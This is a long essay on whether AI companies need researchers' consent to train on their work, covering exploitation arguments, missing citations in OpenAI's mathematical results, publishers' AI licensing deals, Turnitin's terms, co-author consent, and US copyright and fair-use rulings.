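More plausibly, publishing permits the uses people expected at the time. By that rule, a company had no clear permission to train on a paper from 1995, although the author might have been delighted to be asked. A mathematician who posts a preprint in December 2026 knows that AI companies will probably train on it. She still hasn't agreed to this in any strong sense, because the only sure way to refuse is not to publish, and few young mathematicians can do that without harming their careers.

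Some researchers would refuse permission because of what the models may do, such as help to fight wars, but publishing has never given researchers control over how others use their work. In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote with some satisfaction that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory. Within forty years it was central to modern cryptography, and hardly anyone thinks cryptographers should have asked number theorists for permission.

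An opt-out would also protect authors less than they might hope. *A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (2023) questions how far developers can honour artists' opt-outs when so many remixes and converted copies of popular pictures are online. Theorems spread just as easily. If surveys and lecture notes have restated a lemma, leaving out the original paper keeps the author's prose out of the model but not her idea. Consent can protect new texts fairly well, since a journal or preprint server could ask each author for it at submission, but it does little to protect ideas already in print.

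### Who profits from unpaid work?

Ghosh and Fossas (2022), in *Can There be Art Without an Artist?*, describe two ways image generators exploit artists. Developers train the models on artists' pictures without permission, and money that used to go to artists goes to the owners of the models. The philosopher Trystan Goetze goes further in *AI Art is Theft* (2024), arguing that image generators involve a kind of labour theft and that, if so, many other AI products do too. A theorem can take as much work as a painting, so researchers might seem to have the same grievance.

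An illustrator lives by selling pictures, so an image generator can take her customers, whereas a mathematician gives her theorems away and lives on a salary, often paid by taxpayers. An AI company that uses her theorem hasn't taken anything she was selling. If the company reaches her next result first, she may lose a grant, a job or a prize, but she could lose those to a human rival too.

Exploitation may describe the problem better than theft. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that one person can take unfair advantage of another even when both agree and both gain. For example, in an English case from 1903, two ships, the *Port Caledonia* and the *Anna*, were in danger, and the master of a tug demanded £1,000 before he would throw a rope. He was promised the money and helped them, but the court cut the payment to £200.

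AI companies' defenders often point out that researchers get excellent AI assistants in return. But people can benefit from a deal and still be exploited, as when a tug charges a ship in danger an extortionate price for a rope. Wertheimer's test of a fair price was roughly what people would pay in an ordinary competitive market. For one paper, that price is probably tiny. If AI companies paid $1 billion to use 50 million papers, each paper would earn $20, and few authors would feel exploited for not receiving it. The same $1 billion could employ 10,000 postdocs for a year at $100,000 each. If companies owe researchers money, it makes more sense to pay the field than to send each author a cheque.

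Wertheimer's examples involve a bargain, however, and AI companies used whatever work they could get without bargaining with most authors. This is closer to free riding, and everybody free-rides on published mathematics. Engineers have used calculus for centuries without paying royalties. Free riding looks less fair when one user gains far more than the others and could easily give something back.

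When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela objects that the company left out its failed attempts, which he compares to winning the lottery and counting only the price of the winning ticket. The figure also leaves out the university salaries behind the papers the model built on, though human mathematicians leave those out too.

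OpenAI did give something back by publishing the proofs for anyone to use. In return for using other people's results, researchers normally publish their own and credit their sources. A company that did both well would have a fairly good answer to the complaint about unpaid work.

### Authors and sources

In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper listed OpenAI as its only author. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Authorship in the AI Age*, compared this to a paper on the Higgs boson that had only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and listed nearly three thousand people at the end. He thought a journal version should name everyone at OpenAI who had worked on the model. He would not add the mathematicians whose papers were in the training data, even if that were possible,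 because researchers cite the people whose work they rely on rather than making them co-authors.

Fortnow's view suggests that training on published research may not be wrong in itself, because companies may learn from it like anyone else. But if they publish a proof that depends on somebody's idea, they should name that person, so any wrong would happen when they write the paper.

In ordinary practice, mathematicians don't usually cite the textbook that taught them calculus, and its author doesn't feel cheated. Most papers in a training set influence a model in the same way, by making it slightly better at mathematics. Their authors can't expect a mention every time somebody uses the model, but they can expect one when a step in a new proof depends on an idea that is recognisably theirs.

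OpenAI seems to have met this standard only partly in May. Fortnow thought the paper had "a healthy references section", but the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood wrote that it didn't properly reference closely related ideas in the literature, according to a reader's comment under Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). The reader quoted the mathematicians' commentary attached to OpenAI's paper, so OpenAI at least published the criticism.

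### A missing citation in August

One of the ten August results concerned sphere packing, the question of how much of space equal balls can fill. In high dimensions nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians try to prove upper bounds. In 2003, Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a method for proving such bounds. It uses a function *f* that depends only on the distance from the origin and is zero or negative from some distance *r* outwards. The Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves, must never be negative.

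Suppose the balls' centres form a regular grid whose nearest points are *r* apart, and each cell of the grid has volume *V*. A classical identity, Poisson summation, makes the sum of *f* over all the grid points equal to the sum of *f̂* over a related grid, divided by *V*. Every term in the sum of *f* except *f*(0) is zero or negative, so that sum is at most *f*(0). Every term in the sum of *f̂* is zero or positive, so dividing that sum by *V* gives at least *f̂*(0)/*V*. Therefore 1/*V* is at most *f*(0)/*f̂*(0). Each cell contains one ball of radius *r*/2, so the balls can fill at most this fraction of space:

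(volume of a ball of radius *r*/2) × *f*(0)/*f̂*(0)

A similar argument covers irregular packings. The hard part is finding a good function.

In *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing* (2016), Cohn and Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University used computers to study the best functions in 8 and 24 dimensions. In 8 dimensions, their best bound exceeded the density of the known packing by less than one part in 10⁵⁹. They also studied the functions' Mellin transform, an integral that records how a function behaves when stretched or shrunk. The transform is useful because it turns the Fourier transform of such a function into a fairly simple symmetry.

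On 3 August, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Miller (2026) complained in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* about OpenAI's account of how the ideas behind the proof had come together. He objected that it presented this use of the Mellin transform as OpenAI's first new idea without citing the 2016 paper. A web search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned the 2016 paper first, but an hour later OpenAI's own document ranked above it.

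Miller was deeply impressed by the main result, which improved on a famous bound from 1978. He thought OpenAI had either been careless about citations or could no longer find the sources of its ideas, perhaps because its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly. He hoped it was the latter. He was much harsher in Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, where he called the company's treatment of earlier work deliberate and "completely systematic" and said it pointed to research misconduct.

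The evidence supports the complaint better than the accusation. Miller stopped reading after the second page, so he can't have established a systematic pattern from that document alone. Under the US government's rules, misconduct requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. One missing reference could be an honest mistake, though missing something that a single search would find looks rather reckless in a paper with this much publicity. Those rules wouldn't bind OpenAI unless it had used federal research money.

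Miller also assumed that OpenAI had trained its model on the 2016 paper. It probably had, since the paper had been free online for ten years, but his complaint doesn't depend on that. Even if the model had come up with the use of the Mellin transform without the paper, OpenAI should still have cited Cohn and Miller because they published the idea first. Leaving their paper out of the training data wouldn't have solved the problem, but a literature search would have.

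Scientific American found a similar fault in OpenAI's announcement of the first non-sofic group. OpenAI had initially written that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". But the key step in the group theory proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and Andreas Thom co-wrote the later one. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper itself. He blamed the company's publicity, which he said was meant more to sound impressive than to be completely accurate.

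OpenAI corrected the announcement. A spokesperson told the magazine that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. On 16 August, Miller added a note to his complaint saying that OpenAI still hadn't replied to him.

OpenAI wrote in the announcement that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, and that putting human names on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent what had happened. This is a reasonable rule about who wrote the proof, but it doesn't cover whose ideas the proof used. A reader who learns that an AI generated the arguments could easily conclude that no human had thought of them before.

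### The Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Before making the proof public, OpenAI had five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, review it for correctness and fair attribution.

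The experts' main worry about correctness was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it had announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak, so the experts wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, concluded that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited".

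The five experts didn't say whose work was omitted, so outsiders can't judge how serious the omission is. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, has worked on constructing quantum field theories since the 1960s. He knows the earlier work as well as anyone, and some of it may be his own. Still, all five signed the finding after accepting the proof, and they had little reason to invent a fault.

Lean can check every step of a proof but not who thought of the step first. Checking that takes time and people who know the literature. Douglas and colleagues wanted to hold such proofs for a short, fixed period and publish them together with an assessment. After others criticised them for keeping the proof back, Douglas and colleagues agreed that physicists should decide on such a policy through an open discussion. Until then, they are immediately releasing everything OpenAI sends them, marked as unassessed.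 This is more open, but the public may hear about a breakthrough weeks before anyone finds out whose work it used.

Mathematicians and physicists have found missing credit in OpenAI's work in May, August and October. That suggests a pattern, but doesn't show that AI-generated papers are worse than human ones, because experts read these proofs far more closely than ordinary papers, and human authors leave out references too.

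### Would better citations be enough?

In September, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter that more than 7,200 people had signed by the 16th. It raised questions about attribution and plagiarism, as M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). But its main argument was that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that producing answers ever faster could destroy the ground from which new ideas grow. A company could do that damage even if it cited every source perfectly.

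Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis, but he objected in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that many mathematicians, including him, care most about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that. He has had early access to some of OpenAI's models but has never taken money from the company. If he is right about his colleagues, citations won't console some of them much. Someone who has spent years on a problem for the pleasure of solving it loses that pleasure when a company solves it, even if the company cites her earlier papers prominently.

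Gowers also recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He took the differences between neighbouring cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and got 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He discovered that repeating this with *n*th powers always ends at 1 × 2 × … × *n*, and he understood the subject much better at school because of it. Euler had proved the case for cubes two centuries earlier, but Gowers didn't know that and lost nothing by it. A solved problem can still teach someone who hasn't seen the answer, though solving it again won't get her a job.

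In the other response on Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI will disrupt a system that gives prestige to whoever solves a hard problem first. He compares this with finding longitude at sea, which once attracted great minds and large rewards but is now something anyone can do with GPS. He has an obvious interest in the outcome, but he has a point that people with a skill aren't entitled to have it stay scarce. His argument doesn't excuse missing citations, however, because the engineers who built GPS made the old navigators' skills less valuable without claiming to have invented them.

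Doğan thinks it naive to expect large companies to share mathematicians' goals, since mathematicians' norms don't govern them. Fournier-Facio answers that OpenAI now takes full part in research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI already accepts this for credit, because its spokesperson claimed that it meets those standards. Critics who want citations are therefore asking for something OpenAI says it already does, but those who want companies to ask before training still have to persuade them to accept a new obligation.

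Mathematicians can also care a lot about other people getting credit. During his dispute with OpenAI over Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster insisted that the key ideas belonged to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, as Scientific American reported, and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Most mathematicians would value that kind of recognition from a colleague more than a $20 payment.

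## Can a publisher, university or co-author consent for someone else?

For most journal articles and academic books, the publisher holds the legal right to permit AI training, although critics who want AI companies to ask first usually imagine them asking the author.

A researcher usually owns the copyright in a paper as soon as she writes it. When a journal accepts the paper, it commonly asks her to sign the copyright over to the publisher, which can then decide who may copy, translate or sell the work, often until 70 years after her death. Some contracts leave the copyright with the author and give the publisher an exclusive licence instead. The effect is much the same if the publisher can sublicense the work, meaning give others permission to use it. Publishers have long used this power to sell translation rights and put books into library databases, and most authors were presumably glad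 of the extra readers.

Publishers use the same power when they make AI deals. University of Edinburgh library guidance says that publishers such as Taylor & Francis and Wiley own the copyright and so don't need authors' consent. This is roughly right for authors who transferred their copyright, but some book contracts are less clear.

### Taylor & Francis and Microsoft

In May 2024 Informa, the British company that owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft in an update for investors. The law lecturer Wellett Potter (2024) writes in *An academic publisher has struck an AI data deal with Microsoft* that the deal covered "access to advanced learning content and data". The Australian Society of Authors put its value at $10 million in the first year, followed by three more years of payments.

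Few academics read updates for investors, and many heard about the deal only in July, when the trade magazine The Bookseller published *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research*. By the end of that month there was a second deal, and Informa's *2024 Half-Year Results* (2024) put the year's AI revenue at more than $75 million (about £58 million), roughly 9% of what Taylor & Francis had earned in all of 2023. The publisher would not name the second company, according to *Academic publisher sells access to researchers' articles to Microsoft AI* in Omnibus, Aarhus University's newspaper.

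Janet Salmons, who had three books with the Taylor & Francis imprint Routledge, asked about the AI deals and published the replies in *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI* (Salmons, 2024). An editor told her that the deals were consistent with her contracts, which didn't allow authors to opt out of a specific use, and that such licensing was a fundamental part of a publisher's job. When Salmons asked to renegotiate, she learned that both AI companies already had her books and that there was "no possibility of withdrawing" them.

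Authors also complained that they weren't being paid. Taylor & Francis replied that they would receive royalties under their contracts, and Informa described the deals as a source of additional royalties, according to The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024*. Both sides may be right, because book contracts usually give the author a share of licensing income, but journal authors seldom receive royalties, so a promise to follow the contract can mean paying them nothing.

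Taylor & Francis signed a one-off data deal worth £15 million in the first half of 2025, according to MarketBeat (2025). Informa's *2025 Half-Year Results* (2025) show that the publisher's underlying revenue grew by 11.9% in that period, but by only 3–4% without such deals. Because its growth depends so much on data licences, the publisher has a strong reason not to let authors veto them.

Other large publishers made similar deals. Wiley expected to earn $44 million, according to Waibel and Hansen's *AI and the struggle for control over research*. Oxford University Press confirmed that it was also working with AI companies, and The Bookseller's *Wiley and Oxford University Press confirm AI partnerships* (2024) found that authors' pay and their chance to opt in seemed to vary. The contracts are mostly secret. *The Uneasy New (Artificial Intelligence) Relationships*, a law article by Agnes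 Gambill West (2026), relies on a tracker kept by the nonprofit Ithaka S+R, which lists many of the terms as undisclosed.

### Publishers that asked first

Cambridge University Press had contracts that might have allowed AI deals. Ben Denne, its director of academic books, said in an interview for Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) that a clause on derivative uses "technically does cover us". But he thought nobody had known about this kind of technology when they signed, so in 2024 the press began writing to its book authors to ask for their consent. It treats silence as a no.

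Authors who agree receive 20% of the net revenue. When a deal is for training a model, the press divides the money evenly among the books. If it earned $5 million from licensing 20,000 books, each book would bring in $250 and its author would get $50, or less if the book had several authors. For search tools that find and quote particular books, the press would prefer to pay according to use, so a popular textbook could earn much more.

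Cambridge says that most authors agreed, but it hasn't published an exact response rate. Authors Alliance reports that Cambridge had contacted about 17,000 authors by January 2025. *Generative AI*, part of Cambridge University Press & Assessment's 2025 annual report, puts the number at more than 40,000 and mentions a "significant revenue-generating deal" with an unnamed customer. In The Bookseller's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment writes to 20k authors*, managing director Mandy Hill said that only a small minority had declined, so the remaining authors presumably never answered. Cambridge has to leave out the work of authors who don't answer, while Taylor & Francis could license it.

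Cambridge doesn't send a letter to people who write chapters in edited books, because it lets the editor agree for all the contributors. Denne said that asking each of them would be impossible, and that they don't usually receive royalties anyway. New book contracts include AI licensing unless the author asks the press to remove the clause, which moves the rule for new books from opt-in towards opt-out. Denne also said that a licence would typically give an AI company two to five years to train on the books, after which the company would destroy its copies but keep the models.

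| Publisher | Known AI income | Could book authors refuse? | What authors get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor & Francis | Over $75 million expected in 2024; a £15 million deal in early 2025 | No | Royalties, if their contract provides them |
| Cambridge | One "significant" deal, sum undisclosed | Yes, and silence counts as no | 20% of net revenue |
| De Gruyter Brill | Undisclosed | Yes, if the contract doesn't clearly cover AI | Royalties, if their contract provides them |
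| Bloomsbury | First deal in 2025, sum undisclosed | Yes, by not opting in | A share of the royalties |

The Bloomsbury terms come from MarketBeat's summary of the publisher's 2025 results. De Gruyter Brill's rule is in its *Information for authors on artificial intelligence*, where the press promises to leave out any book whose author receives the new contract terms and doesn't sign them. It sends those terms only when the old contract doesn't give it an "unequivocal right" to license the book, so an author who signed a broader contract years ago, probably without thinking about it, may not receive them. Cambridge, by contrast, asked its authors even though it thought the law probably didn't require it to.

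### What authors say they want

MIT Press asked its authors before making any deal. In November 2024 it emailed about 6,000 of them to ask whether, and under what conditions, they would support licensing their work for AI training. The email explained that AI companies and data brokers had offered money and that the press's books were "already being used for training purposes" without a deal, as 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Trying to Get MIT Press Books* reports. More than 850 authors, about 14%, replied.

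*Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of respondents were open to licensing on certain conditions, usually payment and reliable credit. About 10% were undecided. Only 3% would allow training without consent, payment or credit, and another 3% would allow it if they got credit. Brand and colleagues write that a "clear majority" supported well-designed partnerships, which seems a little generous for 50%. People with strong feelings are also more likely to answer a survey email, and the 86% who didn't answer may care less either way.

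A larger British survey shows how much the wording matters. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) collects money for writers when others copy their work. Its *A Brave New World?* reports 13,574 responses to a questionnaire from the summer of 2024, 4,009 of them from people who described themselves mainly as academics.

| What ALCS asked, in short | Yes | No | Unsure or "it depends" |
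|---|---|---|---|
| Should you be asked for permission if AI models train on your work? | 91% | 3% | 7% |
| If ALCS could get compensation for future training, would you want to be part of this? | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| Would you be happy to support a licence for training AI? | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Would you expect to be able to opt out of any licensing scheme? | 72% | 5% | 23% |

In the ALCS survey, 81% of respondents supported licensing when the question mentioned compensation and said that separate deals with each writer weren't practical. Support among the same people was 48% when the question mentioned neither. ALCS put the 81% in its summary and left out the 48%. Both figures reflect real opinions, but a publisher arguing that authors favour licensing could cite the first, and an opponent could cite the second.

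ALCS also asked in its survey who should manage AI licences. About 81% of respondents chose ALCS and 4% chose their publisher. Most respondents were ALCS members, so this doesn't prove that writers distrust publishers. Still, 4% is very low for people who had already trusted a publisher with their books.

Academics were less worried than other writers about AI training on their work, possibly because they mostly live on salaries. About 68% were concerned, compared with 82% of journalists and scriptwriters. In another survey of more than 2,000 researchers, Oxford University Press's *How are researchers responding to AI?* (2024), many worried about intellectual property and mistrusted AI companies, even though most used AI tools.

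### When is a legal right enough?

Taylor & Francis could argue that Salmons had already agreed. She signed a contract that let the publisher license her books. Like an open licence, that permission can cover uses nobody had thought of when it was given. It would be hard to run a publishing business if every new technology meant writing to every author.

Salmons replied that large language models didn't exist when she signed. The Australian Society of Authors likewise calls training a "new unforeseen use" that needs explicit consent. But an unforeseen use isn't always objectionable. Suppose a songwriter signed a contract in 1965 that let a music company license her songs in any medium. When the company puts them on a streaming service, she has little to complain about except perhaps the royalty rate, because people are still listening to her songs under her name. If the company lets a political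 party play them at rallies, she has a much better complaint, even though the contract may allow that too.

A publisher's moral authority to consent for an author depends on whether the new use serves the purpose for which she signed the contract. Academics usually sign over their rights so that people will read their work and know who wrote it. An AI search tool that finds a passage in a book and cites the author serves both purposes. Training a model may spread the author's ideas, but it often separates them from her name. A publisher therefore has more moral authority to license a book for search than for training, even if one clause covers both. Cambridge comes close to this view. Denne called attribution a "red line" and said that the press ended preliminary talks with companies that thought it impossible.

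It also matters who is harmed if the publisher judges badly. Taylor & Francis gets the money, while Salmons worries that a chatbot will garble her work and put her name on the result. A publisher that keeps most of the gain and has little to lose is not well placed to decide alone what is good for its authors.

Publishers can reasonably reply that AI companies may take the books anyway. Cambridge complains that Meta used pirated copies of its authors' work. Unlike scraping, a licence brings some money and some rules. Taylor & Francis says on its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for academic research* that its agreements protect content from unauthorised access and limit how much text a model may reproduce word for word. Cambridge has told governments that licensing is a proven way to support AI while protecting authors, according to Research Information's *Cambridge urges licensing safeguards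 for training LLMs*. On this view, an author who refuses a licence may lose her royalty and still have her book used for training.

This is a strong argument for licensing, but not for licensing without asking first. Cambridge asked its authors and still licensed their work. Hill said that asking was a "huge extra investment" and made the process harder, and some books with several authors are stuck because one author hasn't agreed. Those are real difficulties, but a company expecting $75 million from its authors' work in a single year could probably have afforded to write to them. Taylor & Francis could at least have told authors about the first deal before handing over the books, when a refusal could still have had an effect.

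Most Taylor & Francis authors might have agreed if the publisher had asked, as most did at Cambridge. That would make the outcome less bad, but Cambridge offered a stated royalty and insisted on citation, and nobody knows how many of its authors would have accepted less.

### Editing firms, Academia.edu and Turnitin

Unpublished work can reach an editing company before a publisher has any rights in it. In *Editing companies are stealing unpublished research to train their AI* (January 2024), the Cambridge professor Alan Blackwell and the freelance editor Zoe Swenson-Wright accused firms that correct researchers' English of training AI on their clients' papers. They say that most firms put permission for this in their small print, while their advertisements lead clients to expect human editors. Publishers often recommend such firms under their own brand without naming them. The clients, who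 pay for the service, are mostly scholars whose first language isn't English.

The article names no firms, so readers can't check its claims against any firm's terms. It quotes one advertisement for an editing tool "trained on millions of research manuscripts", which could mean clients' drafts or published papers. If the accusation is right, these researchers have a stronger complaint than Salmons. She gave her publisher broad rights in return for publication, while they handed over confidential drafts to have the grammar fixed. Blackwell and Swenson-Wright sensibly suggest that firms offer a cheaper service that uses AI and a more expensive one that keeps the paper fully confidential, so that clients can see they are giving up confidentiality for a lower price.

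Academia.edu, a commercial site where researchers post papers, caused a similar row in September 2025. Its new terms gave the company a broad licence to use members' papers and personal information, including their names and voices. Some academics closed their accounts in protest. Members could at least leave, but a co-author could still upload the work of a researcher who had never joined.

Students have much less choice about Turnitin, which checks essays for plagiarism and, more recently, for AI writing. About 98% of UK universities use it, according to Cristina Carrillo's *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (2026). Turnitin proposed a new user agreement, due to start in July 2026, that would have allowed it to use students' submissions to improve or develop AI tools. After universities objected, Turnitin postponed the change until at least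 September 2027.

Several universities decided to leave anyway. Southampton said in August that it would not renew its contract, and Turnitin denied the accusations against it (Times Higher Education, *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI*, 2026). Newcastle followed, citing the same worry. Westminster is also leaving, but for other reasons, including that plagiarism checks do little against students who use AI. On 23 November University College London blamed the proposed agreement when it said that it would phase out Turnitin's Feedback Studio this academic year for submitting and marking work (Times Higher Education, *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns*, 2026).

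In Georgia Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026), a Turnitin spokesperson says the company doesn't train a generative model but a classifier, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A classifier produces only a score, so it can't pass a student's argument on to somebody else. That answers the main fear about stolen ideas, though a student might still object to helping build a detector that sometimes accuses honest people.

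A student who has to submit her dissertation through Turnitin can't refuse the terms without risking her degree, so her consent would have been weak whatever the model did. *A supplier shouldn't be able to rewrite who owns students' essays* (Sam Dickinson, 2026) argues that removing names doesn't settle who may license an essay, and neither do university regulations. The university chose Turnitin, so it is better placed than any student to refuse, and these universities have used that power well.

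### Universities as customers

Universities also buy ChatGPT and Claude accounts for their staff. Since the organisation decides whether to opt in to training, an administrator could, in principle, agree for thousands of researchers at once. But many universities, by custom or policy, let academics keep the copyright in their scholarly writing, so a university that opted in could be permitting training on drafts it doesn't own.

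Refusing on researchers' behalf is much easier to defend than consenting for them. An institution doesn't need everybody's permission to refuse, because researchers can reverse that choice for themselves. A chemist whose university keeps training off can still contribute by using a personal account or publishing her data. If the university switches training on, a chemist who objects may find out only after the company has trained on her drafts.

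MIT set up a working group on these questions in 2025 and released its advice in August 2026. MIT's *Recommendations* (2026) encourage staff to find out who has rights in a text before using it for AI, and suggest that the university push the AI companies it already works with to protect authors' interests. The group admits that the MIT offices that hold or publish scholarly work may want different terms. The library wants rights to train models on other publishers' texts for non-commercial research, while the university's press has its own authors to protect. Because a university buys, sells and produces the same material, it can hardly take a single position on behalf of its researchers.

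### Co-authors

Cambridge University Press won't license a jointly written book for AI training until all of its contracted authors agree, whereas AI companies ask only the account holder for permission to train on a chat. If a biologist pastes a joint draft into a personal ChatGPT account with the training setting on, OpenAI may train on her co-authors' paragraphs as well as her own, and they may never know.

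The risk that a draft will be exposed to AI training grows quickly with the size of the team, because it takes only one author who has left training on. Suppose five people write a paper, each pastes the draft into a personal account, and each has an 80% chance of having switched training off. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five have done so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Researchers commonly show a joint draft to a trusted colleague without asking their co-authors, who rarely mind because they expect the colleague to keep it private. Using an AI assistant that doesn't train on the draft is fairly similar. Letting a company train on the draft is more like sending it to a stranger who may use it in their own work, and most people would want to be consulted before a co-author did that.

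MIT advises researchers who work with companies or other institutions to agree at the start of a project on how they will use the material it produces. A group of three mathematicians would also benefit from this conversation, which might take five minutes. They could agree to use only university accounts, or to turn training off and avoid the feedback buttons. A group that size could also share one of OpenAI's free academic grants.

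Such agreements are harder to reach between a supervisor and a doctoral student. The student may have written most of the draft and have the most to lose if the idea gets out, but she depends on her supervisor for references and perhaps for her salary, so she is unlikely to ask which account he uses. He should tell her which one it is before he pastes in her chapter, and let her say no.

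## What does the law protect?

If a doctoral student's idea leaks through her supervisor's ChatGPT account, the law will probably help her less than she expects. Copyright protects the way she wrote the idea down, but anyone may use the idea itself. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods, principles and discoveries from protection, however an author describes them.

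### One theorem, written twice

In any group of six people, either three of them all know one another or three of them are all strangers. Suppose the student was the first to prove this and wrote the proof as follows. Ana, one of the six, either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows Ben, Chloe and Dev. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ana all know one another. If no two of them do, Ben, Chloe and Dev are three strangers. The other case works the same way.

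A rival reads this and writes a different version. Every pair of six dots is joined by a red or a blue line. Five lines leave any dot, so at least three of them share a colour, say red. If a red line joins two of the dots at the other ends of those three lines, there is a red triangle. If not, those three dots form a blue triangle.

The two versions contain the same argument but share almost no wording. The student can stop people from reprinting her paragraph about Ana, but she can't stop the rival from using her clever idea of starting with one person and then looking at the larger group. The rival has no legal duty to cite her either.

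When a theorem can be stated in only a few sensible ways, a court may well let other people copy the statement word for word. Lawyers call this merger, because the idea and its expression cannot be separated.

The US Supreme Court established the principle in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden had written a book about his bookkeeping system, and his widow tried to stop a rival from selling account books that worked in a similar way. The Court ruled for the rival. As an example, it wrote that copyright in a mathematical work doesn't let its author stop an engineer from using its methods.

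Most researchers would want this rule, because without it whoever proved a theorem first could charge everyone who built on it while the copyright lasted. But the rule leaves credit mostly to custom. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had copied an old television series whose copyright had expired, edited it and sold it under its own name. The Supreme Court refused to use trademark law to make the company name the original producers. Research misconduct rules cover some stolen credit, but they seldom apply to AI companies.

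Patents protect some ideas, such as a new drug or an industrial process, but not theorems. An inventor has to apply for a patent, usually before making the idea public.

If OpenAI's model had learned a technique from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts and then written its own proof, the proof would probably not infringe their copyright. Any copyright claim would have to be about the copies of the drafts that OpenAI made during training. American lawsuits over AI training mostly concern such copies.

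### Fair use in the American courts

Copying a protected work without permission is infringement unless an exception applies. The main American exception is fair use, and judges consider four factors when they apply it:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the original work
- how much of it the user took
- the effect on the market for the original

Courts have no formula for weighing the fair use factors. The first factor often depends on whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

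Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the factors to Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors. According to his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, at least five million of them from Library Genesis. It later bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. A manager had emailed major publishers about licences in the spring of 2024 but let the conversations lapse.

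Judge Alsup considered each use separately. He held that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and that scanning books Anthropic had paid for was also fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.

He accepted the comparison between a model and a human reader that defenders of training often make. People may have to pay for access to a book, he wrote, but making them pay each time they remembered it or drew on it would be "unthinkable". He also relied on the fact that the authors didn't claim Claude had ever given users copies of their books. If it had, he said, they would have a different case.

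Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors, mostly famous novelists, had sued over Meta's Llama models. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Chhabria thought that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with competing books and then fewer people will bother to write them. Alsup had compared this to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria replied that a class of children is nothing like a product with which one person can generate countless books.

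Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the authors had offered no evidence that their own sales would suffer. He rejected their arguments that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. He stressed that the ruling affected only these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

The third ruling concerned a search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court decisions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court decisions, and took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence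 Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw.

Ross's users never saw a headnote, only passages from public court decisions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why this didn't excuse the copying. The judges looked at what the training was for, and both products helped people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court decisions but used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying."

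| Factor | Bartz (training copies) | Kadrey | Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For the company | For the company | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Slightly for |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | For, because the authors lacked evidence | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

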